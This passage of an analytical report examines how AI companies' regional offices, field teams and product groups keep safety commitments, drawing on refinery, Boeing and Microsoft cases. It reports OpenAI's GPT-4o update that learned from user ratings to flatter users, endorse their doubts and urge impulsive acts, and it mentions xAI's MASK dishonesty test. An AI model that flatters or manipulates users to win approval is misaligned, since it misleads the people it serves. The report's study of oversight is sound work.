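| Model before local changes | 70% | 70% |
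| Released product | 88% | 71% |

The model's weak Portuguese can't explain the gap, because both offices started with the same model. Most of the difference must have arisen between then and the release, though not necessarily because of the quality of the offices' work. A large Brazilian customer may have demanded looser settings, for instance, or Lisbon may have had a bigger budget. The prompts might also suit European Portuguese better, so the auditor should repeat the test with prompts written in Brazil.

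She then needs the office's records again. If the São Paulo file shows that the office tested the product in Portuguese before the launch, recorded a score of about 71% and asked for a delay that head office refused, the office did its job and head office has to explain the decision. If the file contains only a signed form and the English results, the office approved a product it hadn't tested for its own customers.

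## What have other industries found when they compared sites?

The Lisbon and São Paulo offices are invented, but investigators have made similar comparisons at real oil refineries, aircraft plants and factories. They questioned staff at several sites, and some also inspected equipment or watched people work. None of these studies covers an AI company, and most of the investigators had far more access than AI companies usually give outsiders.

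### Five refineries with one owner

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel, and BP formed and paid for one. Former secretary of state James A. Baker III chaired it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries. It did not investigate the accident.

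The panel concentrated on process safety, which means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one person.

The panel's staff interviewed more than 700 people. No lawyer or union representative sat in on the interviews with hourly workers, though BP's lawyers attended those with senior refinery managers. The panel also wrote an anonymous survey of 65 statements, such as that workers don't bother to report minor incidents. Of the 10,298 employees and contractors, 72% replied. Between February and June 2006, technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries to find out whether staff followed the safety procedures or had only "paper systems". At Texas City, the panel relied mainly on an audit that BP had already agreed to in a settlement with the workplace safety regulator.

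| Refinery | Hourly workers interviewed | Managers and professionals interviewed | Survey response | Trust between managers and workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 60 | 88 | 67% | Generally positive |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 75 | 45 | 74% | Very positive |
| Texas City, Texas | 91 | 88 | 76% | Not established; culture improving |
| Toledo, Ohio | 58 | 68 | 71% | Not established |
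| Whiting, Indiana | 76 | 60 | 65% | Not established; culture improving |

Each refinery had its own safety culture, and some promoted process safety far better than others. Response rates were a poor indicator of trust, since Texas City had the highest rate.

Cherry Point's good result calls for some caution. At the other four refineries, a union helped BP draw up the list of employees from which the panel chose its interviewees. Cherry Point had no union, so BP drew up the list alone. That could have made the interviews there more favourable, but it could not have affected the survey, which was open to everyone.

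The Baker Panel found that people at all five refineries, even the better ones, tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about major risks. BP had given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. Some problems dated from before BP bought the refineries, so an auditor who finds a weak office in an AI company should ask whether the company acquired it.

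A combined survey figure could have hidden a weak site, as combined figures for staffing and review coverage can. The panel thought a statement deserved management's attention once about 20% of answers were negative. Toledo supplied only 7% of all responses, so even a very bad result there would have moved the total by only a few points.

### Records that nobody acted on

The consultants' most alarming discovery, at Whiting, involved rupture disks, which are thin plates that burst when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, letting the contents reach a relief valve. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, the disk may burst too late. The consultants found such pressure on one tower and read two years of quarterly logs. Every log showed higher pressure than intended at seven of the eight disks.

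So someone had done the check and recorded the result each quarter, but the fault remained. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants pointed it out. Whiting would have received full marks for those two years if it had been judged by the number of checks completed. An AI company's office could likewise record the same poor Portuguese test score before every launch without fixing the problem.

BP often failed to finish fixing problems it had found. The panel saw the same audit findings more than once at BP's refineries, and overdue equipment inspections and tests were a particular weakness. BP's audits focused on whether the legally required systems existed, with little sign that they checked whether those systems worked. The panel also worried that BP relied too much on its own auditors.

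Head office could not easily see problems at individual refineries because managers combined the refineries' figures at each stage of reporting. By the time formal reports reached the division responsible for refining and marketing, they no longer gave separate results for each refinery. The panel concluded that executives either did not receive the warning signs from particular refineries or did not respond to them effectively. It could not tell which, and better reporting would help only with the first problem.

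BP's executives also mistook a fall in the company's personal injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated a fall in complaints about rude answers as evidence that its models were less likely to help someone build a weapon.

Head office may have made things worse by overloading refinery staff with well-meant initiatives. A regional office that receives a new safety form every month may have the same problem, particularly if nobody withdraws the old ones.

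The panel's survey had never been used before, so the panel could compare BP's refineries with each other but not with other companies' refineries or with their own past. The consultants moved on once they had found a weakness in an area, so the number of faults they listed at each refinery can't be used to score the refineries. BP also withheld some documents from the panel, including personnel evaluations and legally privileged papers.

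BP's funding of the panel is a reason for caution, but the panel criticized the company. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible". Merritt was not neutral, since her agency had asked for the panel and she had appeared in a video encouraging workers to take the survey. Still, the agency's own investigation reached a compatible conclusion, blaming the disaster on deficiencies at all levels of BP.

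### Boeing's managers and everyone else

There was a wide gap between Boeing's safety policy and its employees' understanding of it. Congress ordered a review of the company's safety management in 2020, after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. An expert panel started work in March 2023, and its report came out in February 2024. Its main finding was a "disconnect" between senior management and workers on safety (Koenig, 2024).

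For the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, panel members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and the results of seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. They also held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, including people at six Boeing locations.

Boeing's policy at the time of the visits described safety as the company's top priority. The panel asked for evidence of this commitment, but nothing it found in the documents, surveys or interviews matched Boeing's description. Executives' pay also gives some idea of the company's priorities, since product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022.

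The panel was especially interested in Boeing's unit members, more than 1,000 Boeing-paid employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, such as approving designs. An AI company's internal reviewers are in a similar position. Boeing had moved the unit members into a separate reporting line to protect their independence, but some engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures also described the old arrangement. Managers could still influence unit members' salaries and the order in which they would be furloughed.

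Unit members outside Renton and Everett, Boeing's main sites in Washington state, felt less supported by the programme's managers, and some engineers felt isolated. The panel also learned that Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA had a formal agreement for reporting safety concerns in Washington, while some other sites had none. It recommended extending such agreements to every site and measuring how awareness of safety culture varied between sites.

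The Boeing panel provides weaker evidence about sites than the Baker Panel because it published no scores for individual locations and relied on surveys that other people had designed for other purposes. Some interviewees also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which might have made them more guarded, though many were critical anyway.

### An approved system that staff did not know

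Boeing's case also shows that official approval of a safety system is poor evidence that staff use it day to day. In 2020 the FAA accepted the commercial aircraft division's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and controlling risks. It judged that the system met the intent of US rules, an industry standard and an international standard.

Three years later the FAA panel found that many employees could not show that they knew the system's purpose or procedures. The panel agreed that the written procedures reflected the official frameworks, but it thought Boeing had focused on satisfying those frameworks when writing them. The procedures did not explain to an average employee what to do. Boeing also kept changing the documents, and the only explanation for one new version of the main manual was "Major Rewrite".

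Boeing required all employees to take training on the system in 2021, 2022 and 2023. It counted how many finished but did not measure what they had learned. Boeing also had an internal website, Speak Up, for raising concerns, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't establish that anyone tracked and resolved those concerns systematically.

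This evidence has limits. Some employees who didn't know the official vocabulary could still describe daily work that fitted parts of the system, and a mechanic who always reports a loose bolt is doing what the system requires, whatever she calls it. Evidence from one company also can't show how often approved systems go unused. Still, a Senate Commerce Committee statement on the findings reasonably called for safety management systems "not in name – but in reality".

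An auditor at an AI company can easily test the same thing by picking ten people at random in each office, describing a feature they might plausibly launch, and asking what they would have to do first. If most of them can't answer, any certificate the office holds is weak evidence that it carries out the company's safety commitments.

### The company's priorities and the supervisor's

People in the same company may work under supervisors with very different attitudes to safety. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, measured supervisors' attitudes separately from the company's. Safety climate is workers' shared view of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with goals such as speed. Workers can think that top management takes safety seriously while their own supervisor tells them to ignore a rule whenever production falls behind.

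The study covered 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized manufacturing plants. The plants belonged to a manufacturers' association, not to one firm. Workers filled in two 27-item questionnaires, which the researchers later cut to 16 items each because many overlapped. One was about top management, for example whether it reacted quickly to reports of hazards. The other was about the worker's direct superior, for example whether they often talked about safety. Over the next three months, observers made seven randomly timed visits to each group and recorded what share of the behaviour they saw was safe. A safety inspector separately examined the hazards in each plant.

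Company climate and group climate had a correlation of 0.41, so they tended to go together but often differed. Group climate had a correlation of 0.38 with safe behaviour, against 0.20 for company climate. Zohar and Luria then asked whether company climate affected behaviour directly or only through the groups. A rough version of their test uses these three correlations. If group climate is held constant, the remaining link between company climate and behaviour is

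(0.20 − 0.41 × 0.38) / (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.05,

which is close to nothing. Their full analysis, which also allowed for how dangerous each plant was, led to the same conclusion: company climate influenced behaviour only through group climate. They thought this was because a supervisor's praise or criticism comes every day, while a pay rise or an annual review is distant and uncertain.

Groups within the same company varied widely. On a five-point scale, group scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 across the whole sample and 0.60 on average within a single company, so two groups in the same company differed almost as much as two groups picked from anywhere in the study. Some of this variation is noise, because each group had only about ten people. Differences between groups were modestly smaller in companies that had more detailed rules or whose workers agreed more about top management's priorities.

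Top management still mattered a good deal. Company climate correlated at 0.46 with the inspector's scores for the plant's physical hazards, which depend on top management's decisions and spending. Influence may be split similarly in an AI company. Head office decides whether to pay for a good fraud filter, while a team's manager has more influence over whether the team tests it properly.

The study can't prove that supervisors caused the behaviour, since careful workers may also make their supervisors more careful. It covered only plants that agreed to take part, and the worst plants may have refused. Beus et al. (2019) later pointed out that researchers validating such questionnaires had not checked whether the scores worked the same way for groups as for individuals. Group scores did predict what the observers saw on their visits, which partly answers this concern.

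### How much plants in one firm differ

*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) gives a much larger estimate of variation inside firms, though for general management rather than safety. It uses a survey of about 35,000 manufacturing plants, conducted with the US Census Bureau in 2010 and again in 2015. The law required plants to reply, which avoids the problem of weak branches failing to answer.

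The survey had 16 questions about how a plant monitored its work, set targets, and promoted or dismissed staff. Each plant received a score from 0 to 1. In 2010, 18% of plants scored at least 0.75 and 27% scored below 0.5. About 40% of the variation in scores was between plants of the same firm.

To see what that percentage means, suppose someone guesses a plant's score and typically misses by 10 points. Learning the average score of the plant's parent firm would reduce her typical error only to about 6 points, because the error shrinks by a factor of √0.4, or about 0.63. An outsider who knows how well an AI company is run as a whole could be similarly uncertain about its office in São Paulo.

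Plants within the same firm varied more when the firm was larger. In an American Economic Association chart based on the same research, the parent firm accounts for 90% of the variation between plants when firms have only two plants, but 58% on average. Bloom and colleagues attribute this largely to big firms operating across more places and industries. This suggests that an AI developer's units will become less alike if it opens offices in ten countries and starts selling to hospitals, banks and armies.

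Local conditions can also change how a plant is run. After Michigan and Indiana passed laws weakening unions in 2012, plants there based pay, promotion and dismissal more on performance than plants in neighbouring states did, but their other practices hardly changed. This fits Kostova and Roth's findings on how host countries influence a multinational's subsidiaries.

A high score in this survey doesn't necessarily mean a plant is safer, because some of the questions are about targets and bonuses. A plant that rewards output very efficiently would score well, but the earlier model of rewards for sales and speed suggests that its staff might do fewer safety checks. The study shows that practices vary within firms, but not that safety varies by the same amount.

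### What carries over to AI companies

The methods should work best for field teams, whose daily work depends heavily on their own managers. An auditor could give every team two short questionnaires, one about head office and one about the team's manager, and compare the results with a sample of the team's customer checks. The Baker Panel protected anonymity by publishing no results for groups of fewer than 15 people, but many field teams are smaller than that. Combining teams would protect their anonymity but could hide a bad team, so interviews may be better.

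Location matters less for software risks than for the risks of an oil refinery, which fall mostly on its workers and neighbours. A product group in one office can release a feature worldwide, so comparing offices by country could miss the unit that creates most of the risk. It makes more sense to compare product groups on releases and field teams on customer checks.

Software may also reduce some of the differences between units. An AI company can install one system that blocks unreviewed releases in every office, whereas BP's executives in London could not stop a pipe in Ohio from corroding. With such a system, units should differ little in whether they complete reviews. They may still differ a lot in how thorough the reviews are, because that depends on people's judgement and on what their manager rewards.

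Refinery inspectors also had decades of engineering codes and regulations to inspect against. They knew, for example, at what pressure a relief valve should open. AI reviewers have fewer agreed standards, and a new model can bring hazards that last year's tests don't cover. Two offices may get different results only because they used different tests, so an auditor should give them the same tests before comparing them.

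Comparing units by the serious harm they cause would be the most direct method, but it works only if serious incidents are common. A careless office with a 5% chance of a serious incident each year still has a 77% chance of a clean record after five years (0.95⁵), so it would often look the same as a careful office with a 1% chance. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 1% a year would take about 300 office-years without an incident. A company with 20 offices would need 15 years, and would replace its models many times in that period.

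Near misses, such as a dangerous feature that someone stops on the morning of its launch, happen more often than serious incidents, so there are more of them to compare. If there are 20 for every serious incident, the careless office would have about five in five years and the careful one about one. But the comparison works only if people report near misses, and the Baker Panel thought that BP's refineries probably reported too few. An office that reports none may be very safe, or its staff may be afraid to speak. Asking staff anonymously whether they trust their manager with bad news would help to tell which.

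## What happened in regional offices and field teams?

Two cases at Microsoft partly involve staff who did not pass bad news upward. In 2022 the company tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, apparently before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the model. In Israel, its sales office served a military intelligence agency that kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Only the Israeli case is clearly about what a regional office did.

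### The Bing test in India

The shared body was the Deployment Safety Board described earlier. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021. The two companies had also agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review, including before a product such as Bing used the model. OpenAI built the models and Microsoft released them to Bing's users, so neither company alone could check the whole process from development to release.

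Microsoft also wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this process, but did not say when. If the board approved GPT-4 in early 2023 and people in India had been using it since the previous autumn, Microsoft's statement would be true but the review would have been months late.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation in June 2024, in a New York Times article that NZ Herald reprinted. He said some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing in India contained an unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

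Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board approved it. It is unclear how this predecessor relates to the processes that Microsoft dated to 2021. An auditor would need to know which body's rules applied in 2022 and whether they covered a limited test.

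In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft may therefore have started the test with an older model and swapped in a newer one later. Such a swap can easily go unreviewed, because the product is already running and nobody has to announce a launch.

Later press reports mostly support Kokotajlo. Windows Central relayed a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The New Yorker published its own investigation in April 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes the relevant passage in *OpenAI #16*. According to the passage, after a meeting of OpenAI's board of directors, an employee took board member Tasha McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive,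 had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. The passage refers to an early version of ChatGPT, while the other accounts name GPT-4.

Microsoft may since have withdrawn its denial. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, the company confirmed after the New Yorker article that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This is weak support for such an important point, because Madhyamam neither quotes the confirmation nor names the person who gave it. A well-documented confirmation would be strong evidence, since Microsoft would be contradicting itself on a point that embarrasses it.

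Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her in his lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. Campbell worked at OpenAI, not on Bing, so she may have been relying on the same internal accounts as Kokotajlo.

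The jury also watched parts of McCauley's recorded deposition. Piedmont Exedra's report of that day includes her statement that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, but it does not mention India. The account of her conversation about "the breach" therefore rests on the New Yorker's reporting and should not be counted as sworn testimony. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). However, Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what Microsoft ran in India.

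Microsoft probably gave Indian users a version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. Several of these four or five accounts may come from the same few people at OpenAI, so they may not be independent. A log of which model answered Indian users on each date, together with the board's dated approval, would settle the question.

### Who decided to test in India?

The group that built Bing, rather than Microsoft's Indian office, probably ran the chatbot's tests in India and Indonesia. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports tests in both countries in November 2022, and an Indian office would have no obvious reason to control a test in Indonesia. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, answered publicly for the Indian test. He wrote that the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had been running "in several markets for a year".

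That group may have been under pressure from senior executives. The Decoder reported that a Microsoft vice-president told the company's AI ethics team, which had just shrunk to seven people, that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pushing hard to get OpenAI's models to consumers "at a very high speed". This fits the earlier account of rewards for speed, but the evidence is circumstantial, because the remark was about consumer products in general and nothing connects it to the decision to test in India.

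An auditor should therefore record separately where a failure happened and which unit caused it. If she blamed the Indian office for this one, Microsoft might retrain reviewers in India while the product group kept swapping models without approval.

Semafor found a post on a Microsoft forum in which a user reported that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed" during the Indian test. Another user wanted the company to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied asked whether the post was about Bing. Parakhin first said that there had been no such negative feedback, but later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

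Users had reported the problem on the company's website months before the public launch. The representative does not seem to have known that the test existed, so she was unlikely to send the complaint to the right people. An auditor can easily check for this by posting a complaint about a product being tested and seeing whether it reaches the team running the test.

### Microsoft Israel

The case in Israel concerns Microsoft's usage policy, which forbids mass surveillance, rather than a safety framework. Much of the dispute is about ordinary cloud storage, although it also involves AI services. Microsoft Israel is the local marketing and sales office, and one of its sales departments dealt with Israel's Ministry of Defense, so the case covers both a regional office and a field team.

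In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) published the conclusions of a first review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct, or that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

Less than three months later, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review. By 25 September the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and Microsoft withdrew certain storage and AI services. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human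 Rights Resource Centre, sources said the company had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms.

In May 2026 Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, announced that he was leaving. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the office's growth under him and does not mention the inquiry. Globes, in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, connected his departure to the inquiry. It reported that Microsoft investigators had visited Israel some weeks earlier to examine the sales department's work, and that they had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to respond to the report and referred to its earlier announcement.

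Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* gives a similar account, apart from one detail that sources at the company rejected. Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026) relays further reporting by the Guardian. In June, Microsoft declared the inquiry complete and published *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its own short account, rather than the law firm's full findings. The evidence for each part of the story varies a good deal:

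| Claim | Microsoft's public position | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services | Found evidence of this | The Guardian reported that the stored data included intercepted calls |
| Local staff withheld information from head office | Not mentioned in its June summary | Globes: investigators looked into this; Arab News: they found that it was true |
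| The general manager left because of the inquiry | Announced his departure without making the link | Globes and Ynet both make it |
| Several governance managers also left | Not mentioned in its June summary | Reported by Globes |
| Microsoft France took over the office for the time being | Declined to respond | Reported by Globes; company sources denied it to Ynet |

The difference between the two versions in the second row is important. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* cites sources who said only that the inquiry examined whether local staff had fully informed the company's leaders, which does not mean it found them at fault. Since Microsoft has not published a finding about its Israeli staff, it is safer to treat the claim that they withheld information as a serious allegation.

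EFF, a digital rights group, complained in May that the public should not have to infer the connection between Haimovich's departure and the investigation. Microsoft's June summary still did not mention the departures, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

### How much was head office's responsibility?

If local staff did hold information back, they may have had commercial reasons. Globes reports the industry's view that Microsoft promoted Haimovich, a prominent salesman to the public sector, partly to win more government business after losing a large government cloud contract to Amazon and Google. His office became one of the three fastest-growing in its group of countries. A manager in that position has much to lose by telling head office that an important customer may be breaking the rules.

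Campaigners suspect that Microsoft is blaming its branch for decisions that its leaders made or accepted. The National (2026) asked whether Haimovich was a scapegoat, and reported that No Azure for Apartheid, a group founded by former Microsoft employees, accused the company of trying to hide its actions. This suspicion has some basis. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of Unit 8200 at the company's headquarters in 2021, and that the agency later received a separate area within Azure. Microsoft says that Nadella did not know what kind of data the agency planned to store there.

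Both accounts could be partly true. Leaders in the United States may have welcomed an important customer without asking much about its plans, while staff in Israel learned the details and kept quiet. To judge how responsible each group was, an auditor would want the original request for the separate area, the name of the person who approved it, and any description of the data that person received.

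Local staff may also have been unable to speak freely. One of the five areas of follow-up in Microsoft's summary is how it manages security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, describe this as a change to how the company oversees employees whose clearances come from foreign governments. An employee with such a clearance might learn what a military customer is doing and be forbidden by law to tell her managers. This would be an extreme form of the conflict between host country and parent company that Kostova and Roth studied, and better training would not remove it. Head office would have to check the customer another way or turn down work it could not check.

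The departure of the governance managers is even harder to interpret. They may have missed a problem, helped to hide it, or objected and been overruled. An outsider who knows only that they left cannot tell which. The difference matters because missing a problem would call for better reviewers, while being overruled would call for reviewers with more power.

### Relying on a branch's own account

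IHRB, an institute that works on business and human rights, says in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the first review reached its conclusion because "those who knew most told the least." If IHRB is right, interviewing more people might not have helped much.

Suppose reviewers interview 30 employees, and each person who knows of a breach has a 10% chance of revealing it. If all 30 know, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only three know, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the other 27 interviews don't raise it. The reviewers could truthfully report that they interviewed 30 people and found no evidence of a breach. The chance of discovery is even lower if the three agree on a story beforehand.

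Records that the branch does not control are a better check. Microsoft says its second investigation used only the company's own business data and never opened the ministry's files, but the investigators still found evidence of storage in the Netherlands and of the use of AI services. The Decoder reports that leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Dutch servers, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. A figure like that gives head office a reason to ask what a customer is storing and to compare the answer with the contract, even though it doesn't show what the files contain.

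The first reviewers had read documents too, and it isn't public which ones. The second review also had an advantage unrelated to its methods, because the Guardian had told Microsoft which agency to look at and what to look for. An auditor visiting an office without such a tip would have to examine the billing and storage records of all the office's large customers, starting with those whose use has grown fastest.

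Microsoft acknowledged a limit to this approach in May 2025. The company cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. In those cases, the local staff who visit the customer may be the only people in the company who know how it uses the product. Head office then relies most on the branch's account, and has no records to check it against.

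Microsoft's central review of Sensitive Uses has a similar weakness. Under the policy described in Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the review starts only when someone notifies the Office of Responsible AI, and a sales team might not do that. Microsoft has added a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which any employee can report a concern to a central group instead of a local manager, anonymously if they wish. This should help an employee who disagrees with her office, but not if everyone in the office prefers to say nothing or the law forbids her to speak.

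### Teams that install AI for customers

Neither case supports a conclusion about the teams that adapt and install models for customers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those teams may not behave like Microsoft's sales staff in Israel, because they may work more closely with engineers, sell to different customers and have different rules to enforce.

Differences between contracts are one reason for caution when comparing companies by how often they breach their terms. Globes reports a belief in the industry that Google and Amazon accepted terms that let the Israeli government collect data more freely than Microsoft's terms do, and that make it harder for the two companies to cancel. If that is correct, a Google sales team could comply fully with its contract while its customer did something that Microsoft would have stopped. Any fault would lie with the people who negotiated the contract,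 and an auditor counting breaches would find fewer at Google than at Microsoft because Google's terms prohibit less.

The most revealing time to check a field team is after the sale, when the customer changes its plans. Suppose a hospital buys a model to transcribe doctors' notes, and a year later asks the engineer on site to make it rank patients by urgency. A check the field team completed before signing the contract would not cover this. The engineer is probably the first person in the AI company to hear of the new use, and she may see it as a small favour for a good customer. Microsoft's June summary includes plans to review how the company applies its policies when the scope of work changes, so Microsoft appears to have recognised this gap, at least for national security customers.

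For any of the three developers, an auditor could choose 20 large customers and compare what each contract allows, what the usage data show, and what the field engineer says the customer does with the system. Where these differ, the auditor would ask who knew and whether they told anyone. This would produce direct evidence about field teams without a leak or a lawsuit.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

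Two cases at Microsoft do not show that it breaks its commitments more often than other AI companies. The public learned about these cases through a former OpenAI researcher, a lawsuit between rich opponents, employee protests, and journalists with access to leaked documents. A company with none of these sources could have a worse record without any cases becoming public.

Here is an invented example with two companies that each have 1,000 customers:

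| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers for whom staff break the usage policy | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that a breach becomes public | 10% | 1% |
| Expected number of public cases | 2 | 2 |

Company B breaks its policy ten times as often as Company A, but newspaper readers would see no difference. If Company A then made it safer for employees to report problems, more of its breaches might become public, and it would look worse than Company B.

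Speaking out can cost employees a lot of money. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, because he would not sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. The company later said it would drop such clauses and release former employees from them. Other employees faced the same choice, and outsiders cannot know how many signed despite having something to report. Several current OpenAI employees supported his group's open letter only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

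Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public than others. Mass surveillance has victims, and people can share screenshots of a chatbot that insults them. But if a field team skips a review for a bank's customer service tool, this may harm nobody for years, so it is unlikely to become news even if such lapses are common. The disputed approvals of GPT-4 features inside OpenAI became public partly through the same lawsuit as the India test, so cases that look separate may depend on one source of information.

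The public rarely learns when a regional office or field team keeps a safety commitment, because people seldom leak the news that an office waited for approval and launched a week late. Microsoft has said it denied some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help after October 2023, which suggests it sometimes refused an important customer, but it has not said how many requests it received or refused.

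This problem affects information that a regulator demands less than it affects leaks, because the company must answer whether or not anyone there wants to talk. The Australian figures on X's regional staff cuts came from such a demand. But regulators choose which companies to question, often after something has gone wrong, so those figures cannot be treated as a random sample of offices.

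## What happened in product groups and at contractors?

There is more public evidence about product groups than about regional offices, because companies publish test results for their models and occasionally explain a launch that went wrong. Several cases involving product groups and outside testing firms are documented well enough to examine what the company promised, who had to act, what they did, the result and how the company replied. The cases show five kinds of failure: a skipped step, a step without authority, a dispute over a rule's scope, an internal rule that conflicts with a public promise, and a duty shared between two organisations that neither carries out.

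### Steps skipped or finished late

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one of them. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The summary includes no reply from Altman.

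The directors would have believed that all three features had passed review, when only one had. The summary doesn't establish whether OpenAI released the other two without approval. If it did, someone skipped a required step. If it held them back, the product group followed the rule, and the failure was in what Altman told the directors. He may also have misunderstood what the joint board had decided. A director could have found out which features the board had approved by asking it for its dated approvals instead of relying on Altman's word.

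In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish what its significant new models can and cannot do. Fortune (2025) describes a similar promise among the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

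That may be true, since a company can test on time and publish the document late. But people were already using the model, and outsiders could not check the company's assurance until the card came out. Neither promise sets a deadline, so Google could argue that it kept both. The word "experimental" works like "pilot" in the earlier Brazilian example. An auditor would want to know when the product group finished its tests, and whether the label reduced the number of tests the model had to pass.

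### When user ratings outweighed testers' doubts

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update got through review.

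OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. But the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The product staff do not seem to have skipped any planned step. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and launched the update.

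Those figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded the model for answers people liked. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether people liked it. If a model's fault is that it has learned to please its users, that fault will tend to improve its results in such a trial. The testers' doubts didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

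By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see the problem clearly. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user figures look good. It also promised to announce small updates, after releasing this one with little notice.

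OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease would have been little help in identifying the bad one in advance. An auditor should therefore also read the testers' comments on the earlier updates and ask which launches testers have stopped since May 2025.

### Does the rule cover a coding model?

In the safety framework it published on 20 August 2025, xAI set an unusually clear criterion for deploying a system, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK (xAI, 2025). The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and counts how often the model contradicts its own apparent belief.

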